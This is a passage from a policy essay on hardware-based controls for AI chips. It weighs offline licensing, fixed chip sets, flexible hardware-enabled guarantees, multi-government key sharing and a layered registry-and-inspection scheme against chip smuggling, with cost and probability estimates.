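0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. If the attacker improves to 99.99% per lock, though, the chance rises to 37%. And a mistake in the design that all the locks share could defeat them all in the same way, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs.

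The licensing body would also have to issue a large number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a thousand locks per chip and two licences per lock per day, so a million chips would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers could sign that many, but a long breakdown at the licensing body would stop all of those chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days and emergency ways to deliver new ones.

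### Fixed sets

In a fixed set, chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with enough outside bandwidth to send text to users but not enough to take part in a large training run. In the other main version, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator could raise or lower.

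How well this works depends almost entirely on the limit. Suppose groups of chips exchange updates 200 times while training the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, whose updates are 140 gigabytes each.

| Outside limit per group | One update | All 200 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 140 seconds | 8 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 39 hours | 324 days |

The first limit would hardly slow this run. US officials have asked for comments on a limit of about that size. The second would still let a group send 250,000 four-byte pieces of text per second, but it would make the training run impractical. A developer who could compress each update a hundredfold would cut the 324 days to about three.

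A tight limit would also affect people who don't train AI, such as scientists whose simulations need many chips to work together. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow such work. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and there is no simple way to replace them in a group whose membership is fixed at the factory.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

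*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can keep signed records of the work. It could then prove a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train" without revealing the model, its data or the exact figure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. Owners could choose, or governments could require, a version that destroys the chip.

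The same device could either check compliance with rules or enforce them. An owner could use it only to prove claims to others, or it could block any training run above a limit. If it enforced the limit, anyone from the owner to a group of governments could hold the power to change the rules, and owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working.

Petrie and colleagues originally hoped that chips could enforce rules without reporting anything to anyone. They now think that is probably infeasible, at least for early devices. A chip can't detect bad intentions. For example, it can't distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to fix from someone looking for one to exploit. Early devices would also need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a list of where the devices are, so even the most ambitious design would depend on a registry.

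Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had built a flexHEG device or tested one against physical attack. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the two years would run from the start of a project.

### Unsolved security problems

Controls on AI chips have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who can take the device apart in private, whereas most computer security protects the owner from other people. An H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine and sign reports about itself, but Nvidia built those features to protect cloud customers, not to withstand a physical attack by the owner.

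Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial users would mostly look for mistakes in software, and existing methods can stop many of them. Well-funded criminal groups could attack some chips physically. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer, but doing that to thousands of chips would be very expensive. A government would gain more by slipping a weakness into the design before manufacture, because that would affect every chip in the production run.

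The earlier formula for the cost of a bypass, C = D/*N* + *c*, implies that designers have to keep *c* high, so that every further chip takes slow and risky work. Making the lock expensive to study is not enough, because that expense can be spread over many chips. Petrie's main imagined opponent is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. If it spent that budget finding one flaw that unlocked all of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China, the development cost would be about $2,200 per chip, or 6% of the $37,500 that each chip fetched in the Russian smuggling deal.

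Secret keys are another weak point. Someone who stole the licensing body's signing key could unlock every chip that relies on it without physical access, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key could disable those chips permanently. Petrie recommends backups, several keyholders and different keys for different batches of chips.

Sealed enclosures could also cause trouble for honest owners. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 enclosures, and each gives one false alarm every ten years. The data centre would have 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each one destroyed a $40,000 chip, the owner would lose $40 million a year. The enclosures also have to let out a lot of heat and allow repairs.

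For these reasons, Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone attacked it, rather than unbreakable hardware. That is a sensible aim for a treaty between countries that allow inspections, but it is much less useful against a smuggler, because nobody will inspect the smuggled hardware.

### What treaties need and what exists

Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms most important for an international treaty are also the least mature. A national regulator can use cloud companies' records and legally required reports. Rival governments can't rely on each other's records, so they would want chips that measure how much computation they perform, proof of how a model was trained, or locks that neither side can remove alone. All of these still need research, and chips that require approval from several governments are only a concept.

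Physical inspection can fill part of this gap. Ansari also counts it among the core tools for a treaty, and inspectors could start now. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. But access can reveal secrets, so the technology matters most to countries that want proof without letting a rival into the building.

Some of the missing technology may not need to be inside the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose attaching taps to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The taps record a fingerprint of all data passing through, and an auditor can later ask to check the data behind any fingerprint. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build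 a demonstration device in a few months.

Research on slowing chips down is also at an early stage. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) cut a GPU's speed by up to 80% with little extra circuitry, but only in simulation.

Any control built into new chips would also miss the chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would run for years with few or no flexHEG guarantees.

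### Seven tests from the older cases

The encryption, mining, drone and device cases suggest seven questions to ask about a design. Does it bind a few large parties instead of millions of people? Does it benefit the owner? Does it leave existing uses alone? Does it keep officials away from private content? Can outsiders check how it works? Does it have a clear legal basis and a way to appeal? Is the damage small if someone evades it once?

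The ratings below are judgments, and the details of a law could change several of them. They assume that each rule covers only new data-centre chips. Location checks by ping are included for comparison.

| Design | Few, large parties | Benefit to owner | No lost use | No access to content | Checkable design | Law and appeal | Small damage from one bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
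| Cloud customer checks | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Inspection | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| Location check by ping | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Good |
| Offline licensing | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Fixed set | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| FlexHEG, checking only | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed |
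| FlexHEG, enforcing rules | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor | Poor |

The first column doesn't distinguish between the designs because its ratings depend on which chips a law covers. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so any of these rules could leave nearly every device unaffected. Extending them all to gaming cards would change every rating in the column to "poor".

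Most of the "mixed" ratings for owners' benefit reflect a possible bargain in which buyers accept a control in return for easier access to chips. CNAS recommends that the US government promise not to apply new export restrictions to chips with approved security features. Clipper's customers never got such a benefit. The promise would have to be binding, and the June text of the Chip Security Act contains no binding promise of this kind.

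Licensing handles appeals badly because a company without a licence has to stop working while a court decides its case. Under an inspection system, a company that disagrees with an inspector can keep working until the court rules.

### Where the tests conflict

Keeping parts of a control secret can make it more secure, but it can also reduce trust. Petrie and colleagues want to publish flexHEG's whole design, which would avoid Clipper's mistake of keeping the design secret. But a cloud company can't publish exactly what makes a customer look suspicious, and an inspectorate can't publish when it will inspect. A customer wrongly refused service may never learn why, which makes the refusal hard to appeal. An independent reviewer who can see the secret criteria would help.

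Covering chips already sold conflicts with leaving existing uses alone. O'Gara and colleagues consider methods that could be added to existing chips especially valuable, because the stock of uncontrolled chips keeps growing. But an update that locks a chip after someone has bought it would repeat what Sony did to PlayStation owners, so adding a check to old chips is easier to defend than adding a lock.

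A remote switch makes a rule more forceful and frightens buyers for the same reason. Several governments could share control of it to reassure them. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, then

*n* − *k* + 1

governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. For five governments, the trade-off looks like this.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop every chip | Stolen keys that unlock every chip |
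|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring more signatures protects against thieves, but it also lets a smaller group of governments shut everyone down by refusing to sign. Requiring three out of five looks like a reasonable compromise, though a buyer would also want to know who the five signatories are.

To make a refusal less drastic, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose licence expires could go back to simple rules that allow work on small clusters, instead of stopping altogether. A university could then continue its smaller experiments during a dispute, though not its largest ones.

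Lawmakers could also make AI developers responsible for shutting down models, instead of regulating the chips. Under a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Such a law would bind a handful of companies that courts can reach, but it would do nothing about smuggled chips.

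### The case for firmer controls

Supporters of chip locks can argue that all softer measures only produce information. A registry, a ping or an inspector can reveal that chips have gone, but the chips still work in Shenzhen. In Becker's terms, licensing removes nearly all the benefit of evasion even if nobody is ever caught, because a smuggled chip stops working when its licence expires. If a $37,500 chip would normally last five years and its licence has one month left, the buyer gets a sixtieth of its useful life, worth about $625.

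A reliable lock might also allow more trade, since a country that Washington distrusts might prefer a licensed chip to none.

Supporters can also point out that if AI suddenly becomes much more dangerous, governments can't add a sophisticated lock to millions of chips in a few weeks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see research now as a way to give governments tools that they may later decide not to use. This is a strong argument for building and attacking prototypes, but a weaker one for selling chips with a dormant switch, because buyers would have to trust that nobody will turn it on, and an attacker might find it first.

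### The case against any control inside the chip

Opponents argue that the lock would burden honest companies, which would have to renew their licences, pay for false alarms and depend on a foreign office to keep their business running. A hostile government, they say, could spend heavily on trying to break the lock and might need to succeed only once. It could also use older chips or make its own. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival country's own chip industry.

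Officials could also use the system for purposes that nobody agreed to. Once every powerful chip needs permission to run, a government can refuse permission to a critic as easily as to a smuggler. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with checks that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. That would help, but a future government could change the requirement. A flaw in the locking mechanism could also outlast the policy, as export-grade encryption did.

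These objections are convincing against a compulsory remote switch today, because no public test shows that it would stop the people it targets. They are much weaker against features that only prove something when the owner asks. CNAS contrasts the Clipper chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, an iPhone security component that helps protect users' data and deter theft. Many AI chips already have comparable features, and using them to answer a ping or prove a chip's identity adds less risk than creating a new power to shut the chip down. Rejecting all controls inside the chip would rule out these modest uses along with the dangerous ones.

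### One layered scheme and three people who meet it

A government could combine the better designs as follows. The numbers are only an illustration.

- Sellers of data-centre AI chips record every buyer, including when someone resells a used chip.
- Owners of more than 1,000 such chips confirm each year where they are and accept surprise inspections.
- Exported chips answer location checks.
- Cloud companies check any customer that uses over 69,000 chip-hours in a year, and compare totals with one another.
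- Buyers in high-risk countries can choose chips with offline licensing in exchange for easier approval, once independent testers have failed to break the lock.
- Anyone refused a purchase or an account can appeal to an independent tribunal.

This scheme does not affect a hobbyist who owns a gaming card or rents eight H100s for a weekend (384 chip-hours). A hobbyist who buys a used data-centre chip has to give the seller a name and address. That is a small burden, similar to registering a drone, but some people will resent it.

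A university laboratory with 256 H100s appears in the registry because its supplier entered the sale. It is below the limit for inspections, and nobody asks what it does with its own chips. If it rents another 512 from a cloud company for two weeks, it uses about 172,000 chip-hours and has to tell the company who it is and what the project is for. The company doesn't see the laboratory's code. If the company refuses because one researcher has links to a restricted institution, the university can appeal. The appeal is the most important protection in this case, since a delay of several months could end a student's project.

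A smuggler sets up a shell company in Malaysia and buys 2,400 chips, as in the case CNAS described. The registry shows a new company with no customers and an unusually large order. The smuggler passes the first inspection and ships the chips to China, where they stop responding to location checks. Inspectors return without warning and find empty racks.

Suppose that the registry would catch such a smuggler 20% of the time, the location checks 40% and the inspectors 30%. If the three work independently, the chance of getting caught is

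1 − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 66%.

A bribed data-centre manager could defeat both the registry and the inspectors, leaving only the 40%. That is still double the 20% at which the broker in the earlier example stopped making a profit.

That broker faced a $4 million penalty, but a smuggler whom US courts can't reach might lose only $500,000 in seized goods and future supplies. With the same $1 million benefit and $200,000 in costs, this smuggler would still expect to clear about $468,000 at a 66% chance of detection. The scheme would then work mainly by exposing the supplier, who has something to lose. If the shell company had accepted licensed chips to get its order approved, the chips would also stop working in China within weeks, provided the lock held.

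The smuggler's customer could rent chips instead. To stay under the limit for customer checks, it would have to split a training run of 10^25 operations across about a hundred accounts. One cloud company might not notice the split, but several companies comparing payment details and working hours probably would. These checks don't apply if the customer has uncontrolled chips of its own.
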